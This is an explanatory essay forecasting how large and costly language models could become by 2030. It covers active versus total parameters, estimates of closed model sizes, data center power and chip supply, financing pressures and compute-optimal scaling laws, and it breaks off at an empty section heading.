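# How large and how costly language models could become by 2030, and whether scale alone would take them past human experts

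## Parameters, tokens and the size of today's models

Large language models are programs that predict text, and developers have improved them partly by making them bigger. Forecasters disagree about where this ends. How large could the biggest model be by 2030, what would it cost to process a piece of text on it, and would size alone make it better than the best humans? A useful test case is a model with 100 trillion active parameters, which are the parameters it uses for each piece of text. No company has announced a model that large, but Vladimir Nesov, who publishes forecasts of AI hardware and model sizes, projects about half that many active parameters for 2031. That makes 100 trillion less far-fetched than it seems when compared with today's models.

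### Parameters and tokens

Models handle text in units called tokens. A common word is usually one token, a rare word several, and English averages roughly three-quarters of a word per token. *Kimi K3*, a large model released in July 2026 by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens. For each token, the model looks up a list of 7,168 numbers and passes it through 93 layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens (a step called attention) and multiplies the list by large tables of numbers. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary, picks one as the next token, adds it to the text and starts over.

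The entries in those tables are the parameters, or weights. Multiplying by a table takes one multiplication and one addition per entry, so processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations (FLOPs) for each parameter used. Nearly every cost estimate for these models starts from that rule.

### Why active and total parameters differ

In the simplest design, called dense, every token passes through every parameter. Most of the largest models now use a mixture of experts instead. The designers replace the biggest tables in each layer with many smaller ones, the "experts", and add a small router that picks a few of them for each token. (The name misleads a little. Nobody assigns one expert to law and another to chemistry; the division of labor emerges in training and rarely follows subjects that a human would recognize.)

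Kimi K3 has 896 experts in each of 92 layers, and a router picks 16 per layer for each token. An expert of this type normally consists of three tables of numbers. With the dimensions Moonshot AI publishes, each table would be 3,584 by 3,072, giving an expert about 33 million parameters. All the experts together would then hold about 2.7 trillion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, and the 16 per layer used for a given token would hold about 49 billion. Each token also passes through the attention tables and two shared experts that always run, which brings the total used per token to 104 billion.

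Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones. Its sparsity, the ratio of total to active parameters, is 27x. Active parameters determine most of the cost of training and of processing input. Total parameters determine the memory needed to serve the model, because any expert may be needed for the next token. Kimi K3 stores its weights at about four bits each, so the weights alone take up roughly 1.4 terabytes.

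A model's total parameter count can mislead on its own. *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, an August 2026 article from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, recounts that Alibaba's research academy built M6, a model with 10 trillion total parameters, in 2021. M6 was extremely sparse and took very little computing to train, just ten days on 512 chips. Small open models now outperform it.

### Pretraining, later training and use

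Parameters start out as random numbers. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous collection of text and other data, compares its predicted probabilities for the next token with the actual token, and adjusts every active parameter slightly to make that token a little more likely. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, averaged over the data. The error on a token is 1.39 if the model gave it a probability of 25%, and 0.69 if the model gave it 50%.

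Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic as making the prediction. The prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token and the adjustment takes about four, so the standard estimate of pretraining compute is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, pretrained its V4 Pro model on more than 32 trillion tokens with 49 billion active parameters, which works out to a little over 9 × 10^24 FLOPs.

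A pretrained model continues text well but does not reliably answer questions or finish tasks. Later training changes that with far less new data. DeepSeek describes two stages for V4. It first trained separate specialist versions of the model on worked examples and by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and the training program uses a score to decide which attempts to favor. It then trained one model to imitate the specialists, which merged their skills. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can score, such as writing proofs or working code.

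Later training can change a model's ability considerably without changing its size. After the French company Mistral released a preview of its Large 4 model in October 2026, it ran three more weeks of reinforcement learning. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 28% to 41%, while its parameter count stayed the same. A difference in ability between two finished models therefore can't be credited to size without first ruling out the effect of later training.

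Once the model is in service, it processes input and output tokens differently. Input tokens are all available at the start, so the chips can process thousands of them in parallel and spend their time on arithmetic. Output tokens are generated one after another, because each depends on the one before. (Systems often guess a few tokens ahead and check the guesses together, which helps by a small factor.) At every generation step, the chips have to fetch the parameters again from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory attached to them, along with the KV cache, the stored intermediate results for the conversation so far, which grows with the conversation's length. Output speed is therefore limited mostly by how fast memory delivers data, and each output token costs more than an input token. Price lists reflect the difference. Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per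 million output tokens for Qwen4-Max, its newest flagship (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). What a provider spends on chip time can be many times lower than the price it charges customers.

A provider can also use more computation on each answer by letting the model reason at length or make many attempts. This inference-time compute can improve the model's ability without changing its parameters.

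### Pure scaling, and two levels of ability

It is hard to tell how well scaling works on its own because developers usually change the method and the size together. Pure scaling means pretraining with more parameters, data and compute while leaving the method otherwise unchanged, and clean examples are rare. Kimi K3 is larger than its predecessor K2, but Moonshot AI also redesigned its architecture and puts the gain at about 2.5x in "overall scaling efficiency". Forecasters account for such gains using effective compute, which is how much compute the older method would have needed for the same result. On Moonshot's figure, K2's method would have needed about 2.5 times the compute to match K3.

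Comparing models with human experts requires two thresholds. A model is at expert level in a field when it matches a competent specialist, and at beyond-genius level when its work is better than that of the best human who has ever worked in the field. Doing competent work faster or more cheaply does not count towards the second threshold, however much it matters commercially.

Both thresholds apply to one field at a time, because the ability of current models is uneven. In Moonshot AI's own tests, Kimi K3 scored 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, but 23.4% on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. It scored 33.4% on τ³-Banking, which simulates customer requests at a bank, and no rival model in the comparison did better. The tests differ in difficulty, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but a single average would mislead both a scientist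 and a bank about how well the model could do their work.

Fields also differ in how people could tell whether a model had reached beyond-genius level. In competitive programming, it would mean beating the highest rating a human has reached on the site Codeforces, where people and models can be rated on the same scale. DeepSeek reports a rating of 3,206 for V4 Pro at maximum reasoning effort. Legal argument and historical writing have no such scale, so the verdict depends on human judges, who may be less skilled than the model whose work they are judging.

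### The largest models with published sizes

The sizes of open-weight models are public because their developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. These are the largest open-weight models from four developers as of late 2026, plus one closed model whose size is also public.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Sparsity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27x |
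| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 25x |
| Qwen4-Max (Alibaba, closed weights) | 2.4 trillion | 71 billion | 34x |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33x |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 20x |

The figures for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro come from the companies' model cards. DeepSeek's card describes the preview version; SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists 1.7 trillion total parameters for the full release of August 2026. Mistral itself states the 1 trillion figure, and the active count comes from Franzen (2026), *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. The figures for the two Qwen models come from a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), which summarizes Alibaba's announcement. Alibaba's name for the older model's downloadable version,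 Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, includes its total and active parameter counts.

Total parameters have grown quickly over the past year or so, but active parameters have not. Mistral's previous flagship, Large 3, had 675 billion total parameters and 41 billion active ones (Mistral, 2025). Ten months later, Large 4 had about 50% more total parameters and 20% more active ones. DeepSeek raised the total from 671 billion in V3.2 to 1.6 trillion in V4 Pro, and the active count from 37 billion to 49 billion. Alibaba kept the total unchanged between its two flagships and cut the active count by a quarter. These developers are adding memory, which is comparatively cheap for them, and limiting the arithmetic per token. Extrapolating from open models alone would not give 100 trillion active parameters by 2030.

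### Estimating the size of closed models

The case for much larger models rests on the closed ones, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish parameter counts for their leading models. Press reports tend to be vague. Chang (2026), for example, writes in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable "are estimated to have trillions of parameters". Outsiders can estimate the counts from four kinds of evidence, none of it very good.

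A model's price per input token puts a ceiling on its active parameter count, provided that the company doesn't sell at a loss, because reading a token takes two operations per active parameter. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens for Claude Mythos 5. If an hour on one of Nvidia's GB300 chips costs $3.30, which is Nesov's estimate for long-term rental, and the chip achieves 60% of its peak of 5 × 10^15 operations per second, then $10 pays for enough computation to read a million tokens with a model of about 16 trillion active parameters. The true number is surely far lower, since Anthropic earns a margin, but the margin can't be worked out from the price. If the ratio of price to size is instead assumed to be the same as for Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, the estimate is about 470 billion, less than a thirtieth of the ceiling.

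Price changes are also hard to interpret. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and $5 for Opus 4.5, which also generated text faster. The lower price and higher speed suggest that Opus 4.5 is a much smaller model. Nesov thinks it may be the same size as its predecessors, and that its price fell when Anthropic got enough of a newer Amazon system with the memory to hold it properly. Both explanations fit the public facts.

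A model's output speed gives a clue to its size. A provider serves many requests together, and between them they use nearly all of the model's experts, so each step of generating text requires reading most of the model's parameters from memory. A rack of 72 GB300 chips takes about 36 milliseconds to read its whole memory once. If a service running on such a rack completes its steps much faster than that, the model must be too small to fill the memory. Slow output suggests a large model, and it contributed to guesses in 2025 about the size of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but it can equally well result from old hardware or from a provider serving many users on each chip to save money.

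**Training compute.** This is the basis of Nesov's estimate for Mythos 5. He starts from the data centers that a leading company had in late 2025 and supposes that it devoted about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or an equivalent number of Amazon's, to one pretraining run of three months. At 40% of peak speed that is 1.3 × 10^27 FLOPs. He then assumes that the model is compute-optimal, which means it has the mix of size and data that gives the lowest prediction error for that compute. For a model with 8x sparsity he takes this to be 120 training tokens per active parameter. With N active parameters, the compute is

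6 × N × 120N = 720N²

and setting that equal to 1.3 × 10^27 gives N of about 1.3 trillion. Multiplying by the assumed sparsity of 8 gives a total of roughly 10 trillion.

The active count varies with the square root of compute, so if the run was half as large, N falls by only 30%. The other assumptions matter more. At 30x sparsity, for which Nesov uses 240 tokens per parameter, the same run would give about 950 billion active parameters and 28 trillion total. Developers also often choose a model smaller than the compute-optimal one because it will be cheaper to serve, in which case these estimates are too high. DeepSeek, for example, trained V4 Pro on some 650 tokens per active parameter. Applying the 240 ratio to its compute would give 81 billion active parameters, but it has 49 billion. The error is larger for Mistral Large 4. Franzen reports that Mistral used 4,000 Grace Blackwell chips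 for roughly two months. At 40% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, that would be about 4 × 10^25 FLOPs, which would imply between 170 and 240 billion active parameters, three to five times the actual number. If Anthropic trained Mythos 5 on as many tokens per active parameter as DeepSeek used for V4 Pro, Nesov's compute figure would imply fewer than 600 billion active parameters.

The size of a closed model can be estimated from how many obscure facts it knows. A model can reason its way to many answers, but it can't deduce the birthplace of a minor official. It has to have stored that fact, and storing facts takes parameters. One can therefore test open models of known size on obscure facts, plot their scores against their sizes, and use the curve to estimate a closed model's size from its score. DeepSeek's results lend this method some support. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual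 questions, the pretrained version of V4 Flash (284 billion total parameters) scored 30.1% and that of V4 Pro (1.6 trillion) scored 55.2%. On TriviaQA, where the facts are better known, the gap was under three points.

But the older V3.2, with 671 billion parameters, scored only 28.3% on the obscure questions, less than a model under half its size. Better data or training evidently made up for the smaller model's missing parameters, so a curve that mixes generations of models will be off by at least that much. Scores also depend on reasoning effort. The finished V4 Pro scored 45.0% when it answered at once and 57.9% at maximum effort. DeepSeek's comparison also puts Claude Opus 4.6 at 46.2% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 75.6%. If scores reflected only size, Opus 4.6 would be smaller than V4 Pro, but Nesov guesses that the Opus 4 series has about 3 trillion total parameters. He may be wrong,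 or Anthropic may have trained Opus to decline when unsure, which would lower its share of correct answers whatever its size.

An article in 钛媒体 puts Mythos 5 at nearly 8 trillion total parameters and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at between 3 and 5 trillion, without explaining how anyone arrived at these figures. It also attributes Mythos 5 to OpenAI in one passage, and it gives Qwen 3.8 3.5 trillion parameters when the figure in Alibaba's own file name is 2.4 trillion. It repeats a rumor of 10 trillion for GPT-6. Nesov got his total of 10 trillion for Mythos 5 by multiplying his active parameter count by an assumed sparsity, so it doesn't confirm the 8 trillion figure. Mythos 5 plausibly has about 8 to 10 trillion total parameters, but this estimate could be off by a factor of two or three.

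The number of active parameters matters most for cost, and it is even less certain than the total. If a model with 8 to 10 trillion total parameters were as sparse as Kimi K3, only 300 to 370 billion would be active, compared with Nesov's figure of 1.3 trillion.

### How far away 100 trillion is

If Nesov is right about Mythos 5, a model with 100 trillion active parameters would have about 77 times as many as the largest model of 2026. If Mythos 5 is instead as sparse as the open models, the ratio is closer to 300. The 100-trillion model would have about 960 times as many active parameters as Kimi K3, and about 2,000 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro or Mistral Large 4.

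Mistaking total parameters for active ones can throw an estimate off by a factor of ten or more, and the mistake is easy to make because rumors and headlines almost always quote the total. A model with 100 trillion total parameters would be 10 to 12 times the estimated size of Mythos 5 and might have only 3 or 4 trillion active. (Comparisons with the human brain, which 钛媒体 says has 100 trillion to a quadrillion synapses, usually use the total as well.) A model with 100 trillion active parameters and Kimi K3's sparsity would have 2.7 quadrillion in total. At four bits each, they would take up about 1,350 terabytes of fast memory, compared with 1.4 terabytes for Kimi K3.

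## How much pretraining compute could exist by 2030

Pretraining compute determines the size of a compute-optimal model, so a forecast of model sizes has to start with data centers. Companies describe data centers by the electric power they can draw, in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

### From gigawatts to operations

Pretraining compute is the product of five numbers: the gigawatts of power assigned to the run, the number of chips per gigawatt, each chip's peak operations per second, the share of that peak the chips reach (utilization), and the length of the run.

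Suppose a company gives 1 GW of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to a run of three months. A rack of 72 chips draws 140 to 180 kilowatts, and networking equipment may add another 10%. A gigawatt therefore supports somewhere between 365,000 and 465,000 chips, and 400,000 is a reasonable middle figure. In 8-bit arithmetic each chip performs up to 5 × 10^15 operations per second. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, from memory or from one another, so forecasters commonly assume 40% utilization. Three months is about 7.8 million seconds, which gives

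400,000 × 5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 6 × 10^27 FLOPs

or more than 600 times the compute that DeepSeek used to pretrain V4 Pro.

The compute in a training run depends on the arithmetic precision and length developers choose, as well as on the data center's power and chip speeds. Blackwell chips run half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, and a seven-month run would do more than twice the work of a three-month one. Two forecasters who assume the same data center can therefore differ by a factor of four or five in their estimates of the run's compute.

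### Nesov's path to 2031

Nesov applies this calculation to one leading AI company. He estimates how much power the company controls at the end of each year, then assumes it uses part of that power (between a quarter and a third from 2027 on) to pretrain the next year's largest model. For every model, he assumes three months of pretraining, 40% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic.

| Year of model | Company's total power, end of previous year | Power for the run | Chips | Pretraining compute (FLOPs) |
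| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 1–2 GW | 0.3 GW | H100 or Amazon's Trainium 2 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| 2027 | 3–4 GW | 1 GW | Blackwell | 6 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | 10 GW | 3 GW | Blackwell | 2 × 10^28 |
| 2029 | 17 GW | 5 GW | Rubin | 8 × 10^28 |
| 2030 | 28 GW | 7 GW | Rubin | 1 × 10^29 |
| 2031 | 40 GW | 11 GW | Feynman | 2.2 × 10^29 |

Rubin and Feynman are the Nvidia chip generations after Blackwell. The training runs mostly use chips one generation behind the newest, because the AI company needs the newest chips to serve its largest models.

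Compute quadruples between 2028 and 2029, although power rises by only two-thirds. The rest of the increase comes from Rubin, which does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per gigawatt as Blackwell. But Nvidia got most of that gain by devoting more of the chip to low-precision arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, by Nesov's figures, Rubin does only about 15% more per gigawatt than Blackwell. If the largest models need higher precision in training, the compute figures from 2029 on are much too high.

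*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI computing, supports the starting point well. It gives estimates for five developers at the end of 2025. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 GW, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier and 0.2 GW the year before that. Epoch's median estimate for Anthropic is the equivalent of 1.19 million H100 chips, so the 200,000 that Nesov supposes for Mythos 5 would have been about a sixth of the company's total.

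Nesov's figure of 3 to 4 GW for the end of 2026 is lower than the outside forecasts cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which are 5 to 6 GW each for OpenAI and Anthropic. But Nesov counts only the compute that a company controls itself, and leaves out the chips that cloud providers use to serve the company's models to their own customers.

Spending provides a rough check on capacity. OpenAI reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud compute in 2025, when its capacity averaged perhaps 1.25 GW, so its rate was about $13 billion per gigawatt per year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026. That would rent about 3 GW at OpenAI's 2025 rate, or 2.4 GW if rents were 30% higher, as Epoch thought they were by May. Either figure is compatible with Anthropic having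 3 GW or a little more by the end of the year.

OpenAI internally forecasts a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, which agrees with Nesov's 10 GW. But this capacity is only planned, and nobody has yet run a data center fleet that large for one AI company.

### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, two years on

In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOPs would probably be feasible by then, and estimated how large a run each of four limits would allow.

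| Limit | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOPs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power at a single campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across a network of US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency limits training because a model's layers have to run in sequence, as do successive updates to its parameters. Beyond some point, extra chips no longer make a run finish sooner. No forecast for 2030 comes near that point. Epoch expected power to run short first, then chips.

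Epoch's power forecast now looks too cautious. Its central estimate was that AI data centers in the United States would have about 30 GW by 2030, ten times the North American total at the end of 2023, and that the largest company would have a third of that. If OpenAI reaches its 2027 target and Anthropic keeps pace, the two companies will together have more than 20 GW by the end of 2027, though not necessarily all in the United States.

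Epoch overestimated how much of that power one run would get, supposing that a company might put 80% of its capacity into a single run. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and R&D, and Epoch later estimated that in 2024 most of the R&D compute went to experiments, not final training runs. This error largely cancels Epoch's underestimate of total power. Epoch expected the largest company to have 8 GW for one run by 2030, while Nesov estimates 7 GW, assuming the company has nearly three times as much power in total and uses a quarter of it for the run.

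Nesov gets only half of Epoch's compute mainly because the estimate assumes a shorter training run. Epoch started from Meta's Llama 3.1, which trained for 72 days, and expected runs three times as long by 2030. That hasn't happened so far. By 2025, Epoch itself reported that frontier runs had settled at around two months, because a developer who trains for too long risks losing to a rival who starts later with better chips and methods. Extending Nesov's 2030 run to 216 days would raise its compute to about 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP.

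The fourfold annual growth has held up as far as anyone outside the companies can check. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOPs. Fourfold annual growth from there gives 5 × 10^26 by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates the same figure for Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of. For mid-2026 the trend gives about 2 × 10^27, a little above Nesov's estimate for Mythos 5, but that estimate can't confirm the trend because it comes from assumptions about data centers.

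Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, puts the largest run of 2030 at 10^29 FLOPs, half the earlier figure and the same as Nesov's. The run would need about 10 GW and a cluster costing about $200 billion. Reaching 10^29 takes only about threefold growth a year, whether from Grok 4 over five years or from 1.3 × 10^27 in 2026, although Epoch presents the run as continuing a trend of four- to fivefold growth a year. It would also be only 200 times larger than Grok 4, while Epoch describes it as 1,000 times larger than the runs of 2025. If the trend continued unbroken, the largest run would reach 5 × 10^29 or more. Both forecasts of 10^29 therefore imply that growth will slow, though only Nesov argues that it will.

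### Why growth should slow between 2028 and 2032

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Nesov first argued from cost that growth in training compute would slow. Between 2022 and 2026 the speed of the largest training system grew by about 3.55x a year. Cheaper computing accounted for only 1.4x of that, and larger budgets for the rest. A system of 100,000 H100s cost $4 to $5 billion to build in 2024, and OpenAI's Blackwell site in Abilene, Texas, was to cost $22 to $28 billion in 2026. If budgets kept growing at that rate, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought $140 billion was barely plausible and $770 billion was out of reach, unless AI had by then become capable enough to transform its commercial prospects.

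When budgets stop growing, pretraining compute grows only 1.4x a year. Growth that used to take one year then takes nearly four, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 takes until about 2050.

Current prices support his sense of the scale. The Information reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, the 7 GW for Nesov's 2030 run would cost $350 billion, and the company's whole 28 GW would cost $1.4 trillion. Epoch's 10 GW cluster would cost $500 billion, well over twice what Epoch estimated.

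A related problem, which Epoch set out in May 2026, is that AI companies' compute has been growing faster than the supply of chips. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2025 while the world's total tripled, which was possible because it and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the total. If both companies keep quadrupling their compute each year while the world's total triples, they will use about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. To sustain fourfold growth from there, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks that would be possible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

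In *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (2026), Nesov shifted the focus from money to manufacturing. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns onto silicon wafers and which only the Dutch company ASML supplies. For decades, each generation of chips packed in many more transistors, so the same number of machines could produce more computing power. But transistors now shrink very little with each generation, and newer processes need more EUV exposures per wafer. Nesov concludes that the computing power the world can manufacture in a year may grow little faster than its stock of EUV machines.

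He expects this to slow growth in two stages. From about 2028, the yearly output of new compute rises only slowly, but the total keeps growing because companies add each year's chips to the ones they have. Around 2032, they start to retire old chips nearly as fast as they install new ones, and the total flattens too. His table shows the first stage, with the company adding 7 GW in 2028, 11 GW in 2029 and 12 GW in 2030.

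### New plants, rival chips and revenue

One reader of the 2026 essay objected that the shortage is temporary, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, is short of factory space in 2026 and 2027 and has a strong incentive to build more for 2028. Nesov answered that EUV machines are scarcer than factory buildings. That may be right, but the argument depends on how many EUV machines ASML can deliver by 2030, which the essay doesn't forecast.

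A reader of the 2025 essay broke the growth down differently, into better chips, more chips and a larger share of them going to each training run. AI was then using only 5% to 10% of TSMC's most advanced capacity, so the number of AI chips could grow quickly by displacing phone and computer chips until AI had taken most of that capacity. After that, he estimated growth of about 1.56x a year, against Nesov's 1.4x. The two rates differ by a factor of about three over a decade, but thed​ifference hardly matters for a forecast to 2030 or 2031.

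Other chip designers are growing fast. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in a recent quarter, 65% more than in the quarter before, according to Epoch AI. This competition should reduce Nvidia's profit margins and make computing cheaper. Nesov calculates that eliminating those margins would cut the cost of a training system by 60% at most, which is worth less than three years of progress at 1.4x a year. Competition also doesn't ease the lithography limit, because TSMC makes both Google's and Nvidia's chips on the same machines. Chinese manufacturers would add to the supply, but export controls have kept them from buying EUV machines.

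Revenue growth is a stronger reason to think that developers could pay for this much compute. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May. Renting the 40 GW that Nesov projects for the end of 2030 would cost over $500 billion a year at the $13 billion per gigawatt that OpenAI seems to have paid in 2025. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 70% a year from its May level to match that, which is far slower than its recent growth, though this would leave nothing for salaries. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as its test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading developers.

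Revenue is a stronger objection to the 2025 version of Nesov's argument than to the 2026 version. A rich company can outbid others for chips, which helps a lot while it uses a tenth of the world's supply but very little once it uses half. New supply shows no sign yet of the forecast slowdown. Epoch found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold per quarter was still growing by 2.5x a year, as it had since 2024.

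### What the fall 2026 sell-off changes

Investors became warier of AI debt soon after Epoch published its assessment of financing in August 2026. Worldwide issuance of AI debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September (Parekh, *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, 2026). From October, investors sold both the bonds and the shares of AI companies, worried that returns would come too slowly to justify the borrowing (The News International, *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts*, 2026, citing Reuters).

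Investors raised borrowing costs much more for some companies than for others. 中财网's *AI债务抛售加剧 基础设施融资风险显著分化* (2026), citing the Reuters analysis, reports how much the extra interest they demand over safe benchmarks rose in the past three months. It rose by 0.15 percentage points for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, 1.78 points for Oracle, and a median of 5.57 points for specialist AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave, whose bonds now yield around 17.5%. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent from companies in all three groups, so part of their planned capacity depends on the borrowers that investors now trust least.

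Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year before (Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*). Together they plan to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026. The top of that range is slightly lower than it was in July because Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion. Microsoft attributed the cut to outside suppliers delivering capacity late, and its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

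But their finances are under strain. Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, and Alphabet's shares dropped almost 13% in a day after its results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. These companies can still borrow cheaply, but their current earnings no longer cover all their spending.

Some Wall Street analysts are trimming their spending forecasts for 2027, while companies that rent out chips report customers lined up for years (Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*). The research firm TrendForce has raised its forecast of 2027 spending growth at nine large cloud companies from 50% to 60%, for a total above $1.5 trillion (Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). But part of that increase will go to more expensive components and racks, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud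 Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026), and so will buy no extra compute. If price-performance still improved by 1.4x, 60% more spending would buy about 2.2 times as much new compute as in 2026. That is already slower than the recent 2.5x, and rising prices will reduce it further.

The news lowers the estimates, mostly for the later years. The chips for a 2027 model are largely in place or on order. The 2028 model depends on companies reaching about 10 GW each by the end of 2027, which requires a lot of construction in a year when specialist builders will find it expensive to raise money.

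If everything in Nesov's table slipped by a year, the 2030 run would shrink only from 10^29 to 8 × 10^28 FLOPs, because it would still use Rubin chips and nearly as many of them. A two-year delay would cut it to 2 × 10^28, since the company would have to train on Blackwell. 10^29 is therefore still a fair central estimate for 2030, though the plausible range extends further below it than above. The 2031 estimate of 2.2 × 10^29 is more sensitive to delay, as a one-year slip would cut it by more than half, and it now looks optimistic.

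## How compute and data determine the size of the model

A budget of 10^29 FLOPs could pay for an enormous model that reads little text or a modest one that reads a great deal. In symbols, the standard estimate of pretraining compute is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. At a fixed budget, a developer who doubles one has to halve the other. The compute-optimal model lies somewhere between the extremes.

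### The best ratio of tokens to parameters

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI gave the first influential answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports their conclusion that model size should grow as compute to the power 0.73 and data only as compute to the power 0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from the same year, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

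Models like GPT-3 turned out to be far too large for their data, as Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed. The team, at Google's DeepMind, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best size in three ways. It trained each size for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest error at each level of compute. It also fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOPs and tried a range of sizes at each, which traced out a valley of error with the best size at the bottom. Finally, it fitted all the results to a formula for the error L:

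L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the error added by having too few parameters, and the term with D is the error added by having too little data. When L is minimized with C = 6ND held fixed, the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are about equal, model size and data both grow roughly as C^(1/2). The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for model size.

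Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, and scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Part of the disagreement with Kaplan came from the learning rate schedule. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule in every run, regardless of the run's length, which made training on less data look less effective than it was.

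With r for the best number of tokens per parameter, the calculation behind Nesov's estimate for Mythos 5 becomes

N = √(C / 6r)

But r varies with the data and the training method. Meta repeated the valley experiment for Llama 3, with budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOPs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that extrapolating the results to the planned budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs gave a model of 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. That is about 41 tokens per parameter, twice Chinchilla's ratio. The extrapolation covered a factor of 3,800 in compute and was sensitive to small changes in the exponent. Meta's published formula, D = 0.29 × C^0.53, gives only about 10.5 trillion tokens at that budget, and the exponent has to be 0.538 to reproduce the 16.55 trillion.

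A model slightly larger or smaller than the best size performs almost as well. Meta found that, near the best size, error varied less with model size as compute budgets grew. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, fitted the same error formula to small models. With their constants, halving the model and doubling its data raises the avoidable part of the error by 3%, which about 18% more compute would offset. Developers therefore lose little performance when they choose a smaller model to save on serving costs.

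### Why sparse models need more data

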